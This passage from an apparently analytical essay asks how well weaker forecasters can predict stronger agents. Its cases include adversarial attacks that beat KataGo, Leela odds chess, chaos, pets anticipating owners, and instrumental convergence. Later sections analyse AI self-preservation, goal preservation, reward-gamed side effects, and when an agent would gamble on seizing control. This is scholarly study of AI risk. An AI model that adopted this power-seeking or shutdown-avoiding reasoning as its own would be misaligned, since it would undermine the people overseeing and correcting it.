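| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the attacker against the December 2023 version won only 27% of its games at 65,536 visits. All four attackers in the table used some form of the ring, which a novice can learn to defend against. Another attacker used a different method, in which KataGo pointlessly lets it capture two stones, and won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

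KataGo appeared in 2019, and many professionals trained with it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their study. KataGo's record was therefore good evidence of how it would perform against opponents who try to play Go well, but not against an opponent who had searched for flaws.

The attack was easier because the attackers could practise against a copy of their opponent for as long as they liked, and the copy didn't learn from its defeats. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, so an agent that changed its play after a few strange losses might be much harder to beat this way. They suggest such a defence but didn't test it. For now, a prediction that a stronger agent will win should also take into account whether its opponent has been able to practise against a copy of it.

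### Starting with too little

Skill can make up for a surprisingly large disadvantage. In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. The Leela Chess Zero project runs versions of its program for odds chess, and they had played over a million games by December 2025.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. Its opponents were rated from 1900 to 2463 and had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed. The project also gives Leela's results at the same odds in fast online games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, who mostly had three minutes each, plus two seconds per move.

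| Opponents at rook odds | Time for the game | Leela won | Drew | Lost | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players without titles | 90 minutes | 9 | 3 | 2 | 75% |
| Titled players | 90 minutes | 9 | 5 | 3 | 68% |
| Top-50 grandmasters | 3 minutes | 39 | 11 | 9 | 75% |

The grandmasters, with an average rating of 2714, did no better with three minutes than untitled players did with ninety. Time is a resource, as pieces are, and extra time helps the player who has more pieces but needs longer to work out how to use them. In the long games, every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 92%.

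The project estimates that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela in a long game at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds. Above those ratings, a forecaster should back the human. But the estimates come from few games, and the Jerusalem players were mostly young and probably better than their ratings.

In a blitz challenge in 2026, Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Strong titled players could win $300 by beating it over a run of games, and they played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating over 2700, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day (Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026)). Leela often steered towards blocked positions in which an extra queen was of little use, and its opponents needed more than 70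 moves on average to beat it.

Experts find it hard to guess how much skill a handicap makes up for. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost to Leela 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. According to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he had done worse at knight odds, and was surprised that the larger handicap didn't help him more.

The same thing happened in Go in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Many experts thought one win would be a success for Shin, and some analysts thought he might need six stones. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten such a strong program in practice, even with two stones. Yet the broadcast's computer estimates gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start. These estimates were probably for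 games in which both sides play as well as a program.

Shin lost the first game. KataGo's second move was one that people seldom play, and Shin thought it might have been a small mistake. But he said afterwards that it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). In the second game he followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. He won that game and the third (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026).

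KataGo also played under a time handicap. It had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Three games are too few to establish what handicap would make the two sides equally likely to win.

### Surroundings that magnify errors

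The pieces on a chessboard stay where the players put them. Much of the world doesn't, and an agent may fail because it can't tell what its actions will lead to. In a *chaotic* system, errors about the present state grow roughly according to

d(t) = d(0)e^(kt),

where d(0) is the error in the first measurement, d(t) is the error after time t, and k is the rate at which errors grow. The formula applies while the error is still small compared with the system.

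Suppose a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size D, which happens at t = ln(D/d(0))/k. Measuring a thousand times more precisely divides d(0) by 1,000, which keeps the forecast useful for an extra ln(1,000)/k, or about 6.9/k. If errors double every day, k is about 0.69 per day and the gain is only ten days. To gain a hundred days, someone would have to measure about 10^30 times more precisely.

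Small measurement errors can quickly ruin a prediction of where a pinball will go. Suppose that each bounce off a bumper multiplies any error about the ball's position by five. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre then grows to almost 8 centimetres in seven bounces, enough for the ball to miss the next bumper. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces. A faster computer doesn't remove this limit, because the limit comes from imprecise measurement.

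The limit applies to the agent as well as the forecaster. However intelligent an agent is, it can't launch the ball so as to hit a chosen bumper on the thirtieth bounce. Some writers conclude that extra intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point, because looking further ahead takes exponentially more resources. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala describes this argument, with weather forecasting as an example. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but points out that this doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them.

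Another reply doesn't depend on longer forecasts. A good pinball player watches the ball and hits it with the flippers when it comes near. The player can't predict the ball's path thirty bounces ahead any better than a beginner can, but will usually score higher.

Feedback works because it stops errors from accumulating. If errors double every day and an agent measures and fully corrects them once a day, the error never exceeds twice the measurement error, whether the task takes a week or a year. The precision the agent needs therefore depends on the time between corrections and hardly at all on the length of the task.

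An agent can also avoid depending on the forecast. A farmer who can't predict next summer's rain can buy insurance, or grow tomatoes in a greenhouse with its own water supply. We can be fairly confident that a competent farmer with enough money will have tomatoes to sell, even though we can't predict whether it will rain on the farm on 1 July.

These replies to the objection from chaos work only if the agent can see what is going wrong and correct it in time. Someone who throws a bottle into the sea with a message for a friend in Lisbon can't influence where it goes after that. The objection is therefore strong when an agent gets only one attempt, or when its goal is itself a chaotic detail, such as rain on a certain day. It is much weaker when the agent can keep adjusting, or can choose from many routes one that it controls.

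Feedback matters for acquiring skill too. Sotala cites Shanteau's 1992 comparison of professions, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well and stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters do well despite the chaos in the atmosphere. They make the same kind of forecast repeatedly and soon find out whether it was right. In fields without such feedback, experienced people may be little better than novices, so experience is a weaker reason to expect someone to succeed. An AI system might learn such a field in some other way, but its skill at chess or programming wouldn't show that it had.

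### Opponents of equal ability

When two equally capable agents want opposite things, each corrects for setbacks and undoes the other's corrections. If ten equal competitors want the same contract and only one can have it, a forecaster can be sure that one of them will get it, but can give each only a 10% chance.

The result may also be something that neither side wants. For example, if a room has a heater set to 24°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C, both run at full power at any temperature in between. The temperature would be easy to predict with only one of them running, but with both, it depends on which is more powerful and on the weather.

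When opponents are equal, their actions can also be harder to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, as in matching pennies, choosing at random gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Lichess points out, in an explanation of Leela's odds games, that a player who abandons random choice to exploit an opponent's habit becomes exploitable too. Someone who always plays paper against an opponent who favors rock will lose once the opponent switches to scissors.

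Leela takes this kind of risk in odds games, where it plays to exploit human mistakes even if that means making moves a perfect opponent could punish. This works well against people, but in *LeelaKnightOdds*, a 2023 forum discussion, Kaufman reports that most of Leela's losses at knight odds came against Stockfish at full strength. Leela can overcome a missing knight only when its opponent is weak enough to make mistakes that give back some of the advantage.

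A forecaster who can't separate two agents by skill should look at what each starts with. When two chess players are about equally good, an extra knight is often enough to make the result predictable. If a game is simple enough for both players to play perfectly, as tic-tac-toe is, the result is predictable even without such an advantage.

Equal ability causes this uncertainty only to the extent that the agents' goals conflict. Ten equally good sailors on the same ship make its arrival more predictable, because they all want to reach port.

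### Predicting the win but not the side effects

A correct prediction of the outcome may cover only a small part of what happens. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose owner wants everything back in its proper place, but whose reward depends on how little clutter is visible. A forecaster who knows about the reward can predict a tidy-looking room, but that prediction leaves open whether the mugs will be in the sink, in the wrong cupboard or under a table.

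The agent corrects whatever would keep it from its goal and has no reason to correct anything else. Everything the goal leaves out therefore depends on the route the agent takes, which a weaker forecaster can't predict. For example, a more capable robot can find more places to put a mug, so the forecaster can become less sure where the mugs will be even as it becomes surer that the room will look tidy. This uncertainty matters more when it affects something the owner cares about, such as whether the robot has put their medicine in the bin.

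Some side effects are predictable because they occur however the agent reaches its goal. The robot, for example, will use electricity wherever it puts the mugs. Other side effects may not appear until long after the agent has reached its goal. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them. In one, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, discarded some of the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years in favor of its own, which top players then adopted.

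Someone who correctly predicted in 2016 that AlphaGo would beat Lee could hardly have predicted how professionals would open their games ten years later. Shin, for example, won his second game against KataGo using a long opening sequence that players call the "AlphaGo joseki".

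## What does a pet that knows its owner's schedule show?

A pet can reliably predict some of what its owner will do without knowing what the owner is trying to achieve. In *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), an interview with Yampolskiy on the podcast *The Diary Of A CEO*, host Steven Bartlett compared people facing a superintelligence to his French bulldog facing him. Yampolskiy answered that the dog can predict that Bartlett will leave and come back, but can't understand why he makes a podcast.

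The dog can predict its owner's departures and returns without knowing the reasons for them. It might also learn that nobody will play with it for an hour and a half after a visitor sits down at a microphone. That would be a good forecast of a recording session, though not a detailed one. But the dog can't predict that an episode will come out on Thursday, because it doesn't know what an episode is.

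### Regularity, goal and mechanism

A forecaster can base a prediction on a *regularity* (what the agent has done before), the agent's *goal*, or its *mechanism* (how it works inside).

Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20°C. The lodger has noticed that the heating comes on at seven every winter morning. The landlord knows the thermostat's setting. The engineer who installed it knows that it takes the temperature from a sensor in the hall. All three make the same correct forecast all winter.

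On the first warm morning in April, the lodger still expects the heating to come on, and the landlord correctly expects it to stay off. The following January, someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor. The landlord expects a warm house, but the engineer knows that the heating will stay off and the bedrooms will get cold. The three had based their forecasts on different things all along, but nobody could have told this from the earlier winter's results.

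Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Two use its mechanism, by relying on either its physics or its design, and the third uses its goal, by treating it as a rational agent. Relying on a regularity in its behavior takes less knowledge than any of these.

The bulldog relies mainly on regularities, though it may also have some grasp of goals. Dogs respond to human signals, but Scientific American's *Your Dog May Not Be a Genius, after All* describes a review by the psychologists Stephen Lea and Britta Osthaus, which found that dogs are no better than other species at learning associations and far from unique in using human cues. Bottlenose dolphins and grey seals are the best at following hand signals.

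A dog that gets up when its owner reaches for the lead may understand that the owner wants to go for a walk, or may only have learned that a walk comes next. We could try to find out which by blocking the front door. A dog that understands the goal should go to the back door, even if no walk has ever started there.

### What animals can anticipate

Animals don't need much intelligence to anticipate a regular event. *Studying food entrainment* (Trzeciak and Steele, 2022) reviews about a century of research on animals that become more active before a regular meal, including honeybees, goldfish and mice. Rabbits usually nurse their young once a day, in the early morning, and the pups become more active beforehand, even though their eyes and ears stay sealed for the first ten days.

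Rats that get food for only a few hours a day start moving about one to three hours before it arrives. According to *Circadian Clocks for All Meal-Times*, an internal clock that meals can reset is enough to explain this, without any higher cognitive process. *Multiple entrained oscillator model of food anticipatory circadian rhythms* (Petersen, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports that rats trained to press a lever for food could anticipate four meals a day at fixed times.

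But the rats' clock lets them anticipate regular meals only if the meals are between about 22 and 29 hours apart. A meal every 18 hours is just as regular as one every 24, and a person who recorded the mealtimes would soon notice the pattern. So an agent can behave regularly and still be unpredictable to a forecaster whose way of learning doesn't fit the pattern.

Gulls in Bristol predict what people will do, though nobody trained them to. For *Urban gulls adapt foraging schedule to human-activity patterns* (2020), Spelt, Soutar and colleagues counted gulls at a school, a waste centre and a park for seven days each. The school, which had breaks at 11:00 and 12:20, averaged 25 gulls at 11:15 and 38 at 12:45, compared with 9 when nobody was eating. The waste centre averaged 134 gulls on weekdays and 73 at weekends, when it was closed. At both places, gulls waited on nearby roofs before the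 food appeared, which suggests that they were predicting it and not just reacting to it.

A gull can predict a school's lunch break reliably and precisely enough to get food, without knowing what a school is for. This is strong evidence against the claim that a forecaster must be as smart as an agent to predict anything useful about it. These forecasts also depend very little on the size of the gap in intelligence. Gulls would do just as well if a simple machine reliably threw out sandwiches at 12:20.

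### A dog that seemed to know more

Some owners say their pets know when they are coming home, even at an unusual time. The best-known case is Jaytee, a terrier cross in the north-west of England. His owner, Pam Smart, lived with her parents, who had noticed that he seemed to go and sit in the porch when she set off for home. In 1994 an Austrian television company filmed him doing so at the moment she started back.

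*Can animals detect when their owners are returning home?* (Wiseman, Smith and Milton, 1998) first lists ordinary explanations for such reports. A pet may know the routine, hear the car, or notice that the people at home are expecting someone. In these cases the pet is forecasting the return, or at least picking up a clue. Other explanations involve human error. For example, a family may remember the one time the pet went to the porch at the right moment and forget its other trips.

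In the 1995 tests, one experimenter drove Smart at least five miles away and told her to go home at a randomly chosen time. Another stayed behind and filmed the dog, Jaytee, without knowing the time. In the first test, Jaytee's first trip to the porch for no obvious reason counted as his signal. Smart then suggested that longer visits were a better sign, so in later tests the visit had to last over two minutes. The last test was at her sister's house, where Jaytee used a window instead of the porch.

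| Test | Smart set off | Jaytee's signal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 21:00 | 19:57 |
| 13 June | 14:18 | 13:59 |
| 4 December | 21:39 | 21:31 |
| 5 December | 10:45 | None |

Jaytee failed all four tests, each of which required him to give the signal within a set period of six or ten minutes around the time Smart left. A dog that gave one signal at random during each session would also fail all four about 80% of the time, while a dog that was right nine times out of ten would fail all four only once in 10,000 sets of tests. So the tests are strong evidence against a reliable ability but can't rule out a weak one.

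The first test also shows how easily a family could get the wrong impression. At 21:04, four minutes after Smart set off, Jaytee went to the porch and stayed for more than six minutes. But a car had just pulled up, and Wiseman and colleagues recorded 13 trips to the porch that evening. Jaytee made at least one trip in 9 of the 13 ten-minute periods before Smart got back, so whatever time she set off, he would probably have gone there within a few minutes.

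Rupert Sheldrake, who had invited Wiseman to investigate, disagreed with the conclusion. *A Dog That Seems to Know When His Owner Is Coming Home* reports more than 100 videotaped experiments with Jaytee. In the experiments where Smart returned at random times, Jaytee was at the window for 4% of the main part of her absence and 55% of her journey home. The paper also reports a similar pattern in the tests by Wiseman and colleagues.

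In *The 'Psychic Pet' Phenomenon*, a reply to Sheldrake, Wiseman and colleagues point out that this pattern would appear if Jaytee waited more the longer his owner was away, because the journey home always comes at the end of her absence. Suppose a dog spends 5% of the first hour at the window, 20% of the second and 50% of the third. If its owner comes home during the third hour, the dog will seem to have noticed that she was returning, but it would have waited just as much if she had stayed out. A fair test would compare how long the dog waits during the third hour on days when she is returning and on days when she isn't.

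If the owner is always back within a few hours, a pet that waits more as time passes is making a sensible forecast from that regularity alone. The tests used random return times, which removed the regularity of a fixed hour, so they don't show whether Jaytee could predict Smart's return on an ordinary working day, and he may well have been good at it.

### When the routine changes

Rats that have learned a mealtime keep expecting food at that time after the meals stop. When Petersen and colleagues kept such rats in constant darkness without food, the rats still pressed a lever at the old mealtimes for several cycles.

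For *The impact of Daylight Saving Time on dog activity*, Nagendran, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted activity sensors to 25 sled dogs in Ontario whose handlers arrived at 7:30 every morning. When daylight saving time ended, the handlers came an hour later by the sun. That morning, the dogs were three times as active as usual in the hour before the handlers arrived, presumably because they expected the handlers at the old time. By the next day, the dogs' activity was nearly back to normal.

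Twenty-nine pet dogs in the same study showed no such change around the time their owners got up. Their owners kept less regular hours, so the dogs may have relied less on the clock. The dogs may also have been reacting to their owners, since the measurement included the half hour after the owner got up.

The sled dogs' mistake led only to an hour of excitement, and they could correct it the next day. *The Problems of Philosophy* (Russell, 1912) describes a mistake that the forecaster can't learn from. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell remarks that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature".

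Suppose the farmer feeds the chicken on 100 mornings and kills it on the 101st. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for learning from repetition, says that if something has happened on all *n* occasions so far, the probability that it will happen next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A chicken that used this rule would estimate a 50% chance of being fed on the first morning, and its estimate would rise each morning until it reached 99% on the day it is killed.

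The rule fails because it assumes that the chance of breakfast is the same every day. The farmer is waiting for the chicken to reach a certain weight, so each meal makes it more likely that the chicken will soon be killed. The chicken counts each meal as evidence that it is safe, but someone who knew the farmer's goal would not.

Checking the chicken's calibration wouldn't reveal the problem either. If it gave breakfast a 99% chance every morning, breakfast would come on 100 mornings out of 101, so the chicken's forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated. Asking the other chickens wouldn't help if they all arrived on the same day, since they would all be wrong on the same morning.

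A forecaster who knows that the farmer raises chickens for meat can predict that the chicken will be killed without knowing the day. Chess and the drive to the airport follow the same pattern. The farmer feeds the chicken and kills it for the same reason, so the farmer's goal doesn't change when the behaviour does.

A pet's first visit to the vet is a milder case. A dog that goes once a year and always expects an ordinary day is right 364 days out of 365. After a few visits it may learn another regularity, that a certain car park leads to an injection. But even if it somehow knew that its owner wanted it to be healthy, it couldn't have predicted the first injection, because it doesn't know that injections can prevent disease.

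The bulldog example therefore shows that a weaker mind can forecast well while circumstances stay the same. It gives no reason to expect the forecasts to hold after circumstances change, and the forecaster may not be able to tell which circumstances matter.

### People aren't pets, and AI systems aren't owners

People have several advantages over the bulldog. They design AI systems and choose what to train them on, whereas nobody designed Bartlett to suit his dog. They can also inspect a system's workings, run copies of it and test it before they rely on it. This gives them at least some access to its goal and mechanism, though how much is a separate question.

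People can also deliberately change the circumstances to test whether a regularity still holds. Wiseman and colleagues did this by picking Smart's return times at random, a test Jaytee could not have devised. Explicit reasoning also lets forecasters use evidence from outside their own experience. A person in the chicken's position might ask why the farm has no old chickens. That question helps only if there were earlier chickens, and a new kind of AI system may have no predecessors.

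In other ways, the bulldog has an easier task than people predicting an advanced AI would. Its owner will be much the same person next week, and his job and need for sleep keep him to a routine. An AI system has no such needs, and its developer can replace the model behind a familiar product overnight. A forecaster who then relies on the old version's record is like a dog that expects a new owner to keep the old owner's hours. Tests of today's systems can measure how much behavior carries over from one version to the next.

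Most owners are kind to their pets. A dog can't foresee a visit to the vet, but the visit usually does it good because its owner wants it to be well. The dog's safety depends much more on the owner's goal than on its forecasts. A farmer's chicken forecasts about as well as the dog, but it is killed because the farmer has a different goal.

A stronger agent can also exploit what a weaker one expects. An owner who hides a pill in a piece of cheese relies on the dog expecting ordinary cheese. The trick works because that expectation has been right hundreds of times. The owner means well, but the same method would work for someone who wanted to poison the dog.

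### The tenth century and the air conditioner

Another popular comparison is between people today and someone in the tenth century trying to foresee twentieth-century methods. *Strong uncontainability* sets Arbital's air-conditioner example in the tenth century and adds that even a builder who imagined the exact blueprint by luck wouldn't expect it to cool a house.

Like the bulldog, the builder could still have made some good forecasts. Anyone who knew that people dislike the heat, and supposed that they would become far more capable, could have predicted cooler houses. Predicting the method was harder. People had long cooled buildings with fans and with towers that caught the wind, so a forecaster who relied on this regularity might have predicted bigger fans and taller towers and missed the most important new method. The example is good evidence that a forecaster can fail to recognise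 a method, but not that the outcome was unpredictable.

Also, people chose this example because they knew how it turned out. A tenth-century forecaster could have predicted that people in the twentieth century would still bake bread, get married and fight wars, but people don't use those predictions to illustrate the limits of foresight. To learn how often such forecasts fail, we would need a list of questions drawn up in advance.

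*Strong uncontainability* gives arguments for and against the view that people today are in the builder's position. People in the tenth century couldn't foresee the methods of the twentieth, even though they belonged to the same species as the people who developed them, and it would be surprising if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature. Human psychology in particular is complicated and poorly understood, and past discoveries about how to influence people have often been surprising.

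People now know some subjects well enough, however, to rule methods out. Chemists understand both the rules of chemical reactions and the physics behind them, so we can be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The forecast is limited to ordinary chemistry because nuclear reactions can turn one element into another. The apparent absence of visitors from other planets gives us a weaker reason to rule out faster-than-light travel, because their absence would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

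The two comparisons also involve different gaps. The tenth-century builder lacked knowledge but had the same kind of brain as a modern engineer, so with a good teacher and enough time, the builder could have learned how an air conditioner works and predicted what it would do. No teacher could explain podcasts to a bulldog. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people could understand a superintelligence's methods after seeing them, or would understand them no better than a chimpanzee understands an air conditioner.

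## What can be predicted about an AI whose goal is unknown?

A forecaster who knows nothing about an AI's goal can still rule out some outcomes, such as the AI turning lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. The forecaster may also be able to predict that the AI will seek things that help with almost any goal. People disagree about whether this is enough to predict how humans would fare in a world with superintelligent AI.

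### Forecasts that need no goal

*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (2013), by Brin, Broderick and colleagues, collects replies to Vinge's claim that nobody can know what the world will be like after superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that prediction only requires giving some possible futures a higher probability than others. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a high probability of winning. A forecaster who can rule out some futures has likewise learned something about the rest.

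Nielsen uses physics and computer science to rule out some abilities an AI might have. Under special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible for an AI too. In 1982, two groups of researchers showed that, under quantum mechanics, no device can copy unknown quantum states. They needed only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so this limit had gone unnoticed for more than fifty years. Known physics may imply other limits that nobody has noticed. Nielsen also mentions Succinct Circuit Value, a problem that neither ordinary nor quantum computers can solve efficiently.

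Ruling something out can sometimes help predict what an AI will do. Radio signals take at least three minutes to reach Mars, so an AI on Earth that operates a vehicle there will have to drive it very slowly or let the vehicle handle sudden obstacles by itself. This is true whether the AI's goal is to study rocks or build a factory.

But most exclusions rule out a method without ruling out the outcome. An AI that can't signal faster than light can still send a message to any computer on Earth in well under a second. Nielsen himself wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

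In the same collection, Bostrom suggests that if several independent agents compete, economic rationality should make some of their behaviour predictable. Suppose ten AI systems sell the same computing service, and customers can easily switch between them. A system that charges much more than its costs will lose customers to a cheaper one, so the price should end up close to cost. A forecaster can predict this without knowing what any of the systems would use the money for.

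The forecast can hold even if some of the systems don't care about money, because those that keep selling at a loss will run out of it and leave the market. Finney (1998), writing on a mailing list for futurists, thought principles of selection might let people predict some behaviour of far superior minds, much as ants can predict some of what humans do. But the forecast could fail if the ten systems agreed to keep the price high, or if a single system had no competitors and could set its own price. Bostrom suspected there might not be several competing agents.

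### A few possible end states

Bostrom also suggested that forecasters could start with the values of whoever builds a superintelligence. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values, and it would share its builders' values if they made no serious mistake. The most influential people of the time probably hold only a fairly small number of different values. Each value has an end state, in which the world contains as much as possible of whatever that value favours. Bostrom predicts that the world would move towards one of these end states and stay there.

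A forecaster who accepts this can list a few possible outcomes without predicting the actions that lead to them. The list may still be hard to use, because even if we knew that a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might not be able to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or imagine what living in that world would be like.

The suggestion also depends on the builders making no serious mistake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence will pursue. The suggestion uses the first, which is to know what the designers want and trust them to build it in. The second applies if the system is a detailed copy of a human brain. It may then keep that person's motives, though copying or later changes could corrupt them. The third, which requires neither kind of knowledge, is to look for means that are useful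 for a wide range of goals.

A forecaster can't infer a system's goal from its intelligence if Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is right. The thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on its final goal, meaning what it wants for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent system could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

We can predict some of an advanced AI's beliefs without knowing its goal. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that as minds with the same information get better at predicting, their predictions tend to converge, because there is only one reality to predict. They needn't have the same goals, any more than two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war do. So we can expect a superintelligence that knows some astronomy to be right about the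 time of the next eclipse, even if we have no idea what it will do that day.

### Means that help with almost any goal

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, says that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", such as a drive to improve themselves. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

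Bostrom lists five things that would be useful for a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. For example, an agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it is still running next year, still has that goal, and has more computers.

Even a modest goal might lead an agent to seek a lot of resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to repeatedly check that there are 32. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but Bostrom says the agent would continue if it had nothing better to do and didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

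He gives exceptions to all this. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent can also stop needing intelligence it already has. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Agents with equally powerful competitors may find that there is nothing left to acquire, or that acquiring more isn't worth the effort.

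Bostrom expects such forecasts to become more useful as an agent gets more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise which means would help. He warns that this doesn't make its specific actions predictable. A forecaster might predict that an AI will try to get more computing power without knowing whether it will rent computers, design better chips or do something nobody has thought of.

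### A choice between four rooms

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a mathematical model by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). Turner and colleagues set out to show that, in a certain sense, most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open.

A robot can turn left into a corridor that leads to one room, or right into a corridor that leads to three. It can choose among the three when it gets there, and will stay forever in whichever room it enters. We don't know what it wants, so we treat the value it puts on each room as a separate random draw from the same range. The best room is equally likely to be any of the four, so the probability that the best room is on the right is 3/4.

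We can therefore predict the robot's first turn with 75% confidence, although we give each room only a 25% chance. If there were 99 rooms on the right, we could predict a right turn with 99% confidence. The argument for self-preservation is similar. Shutting down is like turning left, because a system that has shut down can't choose anything else, whereas one that keeps running has many options.

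The robot gains from having more rooms on the right only if they differ in ways it cares about and it can choose among them. If the three rooms are nearly identical, the robot will value them nearly equally, and the probability of a right turn falls towards 1/2. The probability also falls to 1/2 if a die picks the room, assuming that each room is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1.

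The example also assumes that the robot's goal is drawn at random. If its designers successfully trained it to want to reach the room on the left, it will turn left, however many rooms are on the right. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts random goals as a way to represent a forecaster's ignorance, but says he hasn't shown that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

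### What random goals do and don't predict

An agent with randomly selected desires won't always keep its options open. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that such an agent would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its desires, and choices that give it more options later. In comments on a draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow explains that the first and last of these biases can conflict. A choice that gives the agent more options is the start of more possible plans, but it may also leave more to chance, and Gallow has "no idea which of these biases will win out" in a particular decision.

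Gallow also says that the best objection to the analysis would target its probability distribution over the agent's desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. The same question applies to anyone who claims that most goals lead to the same behaviour, because "most" has no definite meaning until someone says how likely each goal is.

Tarsney tries to assume as little as possible about the AI's goal. His random agent has some preferences between outcomes, but no outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite, and no set of preferences is ruled out in advance. He then measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes.

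Suppose an agent is equally likely to prefer any of three rooms, and can take either the keys to rooms 1 and 2 or the keys to all three. If it prefers room 3, it will take all three keys. Otherwise it has no preference between the sets, and if it then tosses a coin, it will take all three keys two-thirds of the time overall. Tarsney proves that an agent with a random goal is always more likely than not to make a choice that keeps all its existing options and adds more. If the choice makes the agent more effective at every goal, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to make it.

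Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, so it may be impossible to say which choice gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example, adapted here to the four rooms. The robot has two buttons. "Veto" lets it cross out one room, and a die then picks one of the other three. "Boost" lets it give one room a 50% chance, leaving about 17% for each of the others. The table shows how likely the robot is to end up in a room it wants.

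| What the robot wants | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Any room except one | 100% | 83% |
| Only one particular room | 33% | 50% |

A robot that is easy to please should press Veto, and one that is hard to please should press Boost. So we have to know something about a robot's goal to predict which button it will press. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can avoid this problem.

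The problem mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control. A robot that can choose its room always gets one it wants. That is at least as good as either button if the robot is easy to please, and better than both if it is hard to please. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power than about agents in a world like ours. Today, even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power, and trying to get it is risky and can rule out a quiet private life.

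The agent's goal matters again if an attempt to gain control could fail. Suppose success would give an agent everything it wants, which we count as 1, and failure would give it nothing. An agent that can expect 0.9 without trying to gain control should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, while an agent that can expect only 0.1 should try if its chance is above 10%. Tarsney says the most interesting next step is to work out how often agents would accept such a gamble, but this would require good assumptions about how they get their goals.

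#### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often treat as one: power would help agents with many different goals, many agents will pursue power, and they will pursue it to an extent that permanently disempowers humanity. He accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

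To predict that an agent with several goals will seize power, then, a forecaster needs to know both that power would be useful to it and that nothing else it cares about would stop it. Knowing that its goals are slightly wrong isn't enough. Thorstad's example is a system that values people drinking green tea only slightly too much. Its goals are misaligned, but that alone gives us little reason to expect a catastrophe.

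A supporter of the argument could reply that Thorstad's restraint comes from human values, which an AI may not have. That is possible, but it makes the forecast depend on which goals AI systems will have, and instrumental convergence was supposed to support forecasts without that knowledge.

Philosophers also dispute the details of the thesis. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although preserving them is on Bostrom's list and is one of Gallow's three biases. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, extra money doesn't promote the goal of an agent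 already certain to succeed.

### An unpredictable goal and a predictable disaster

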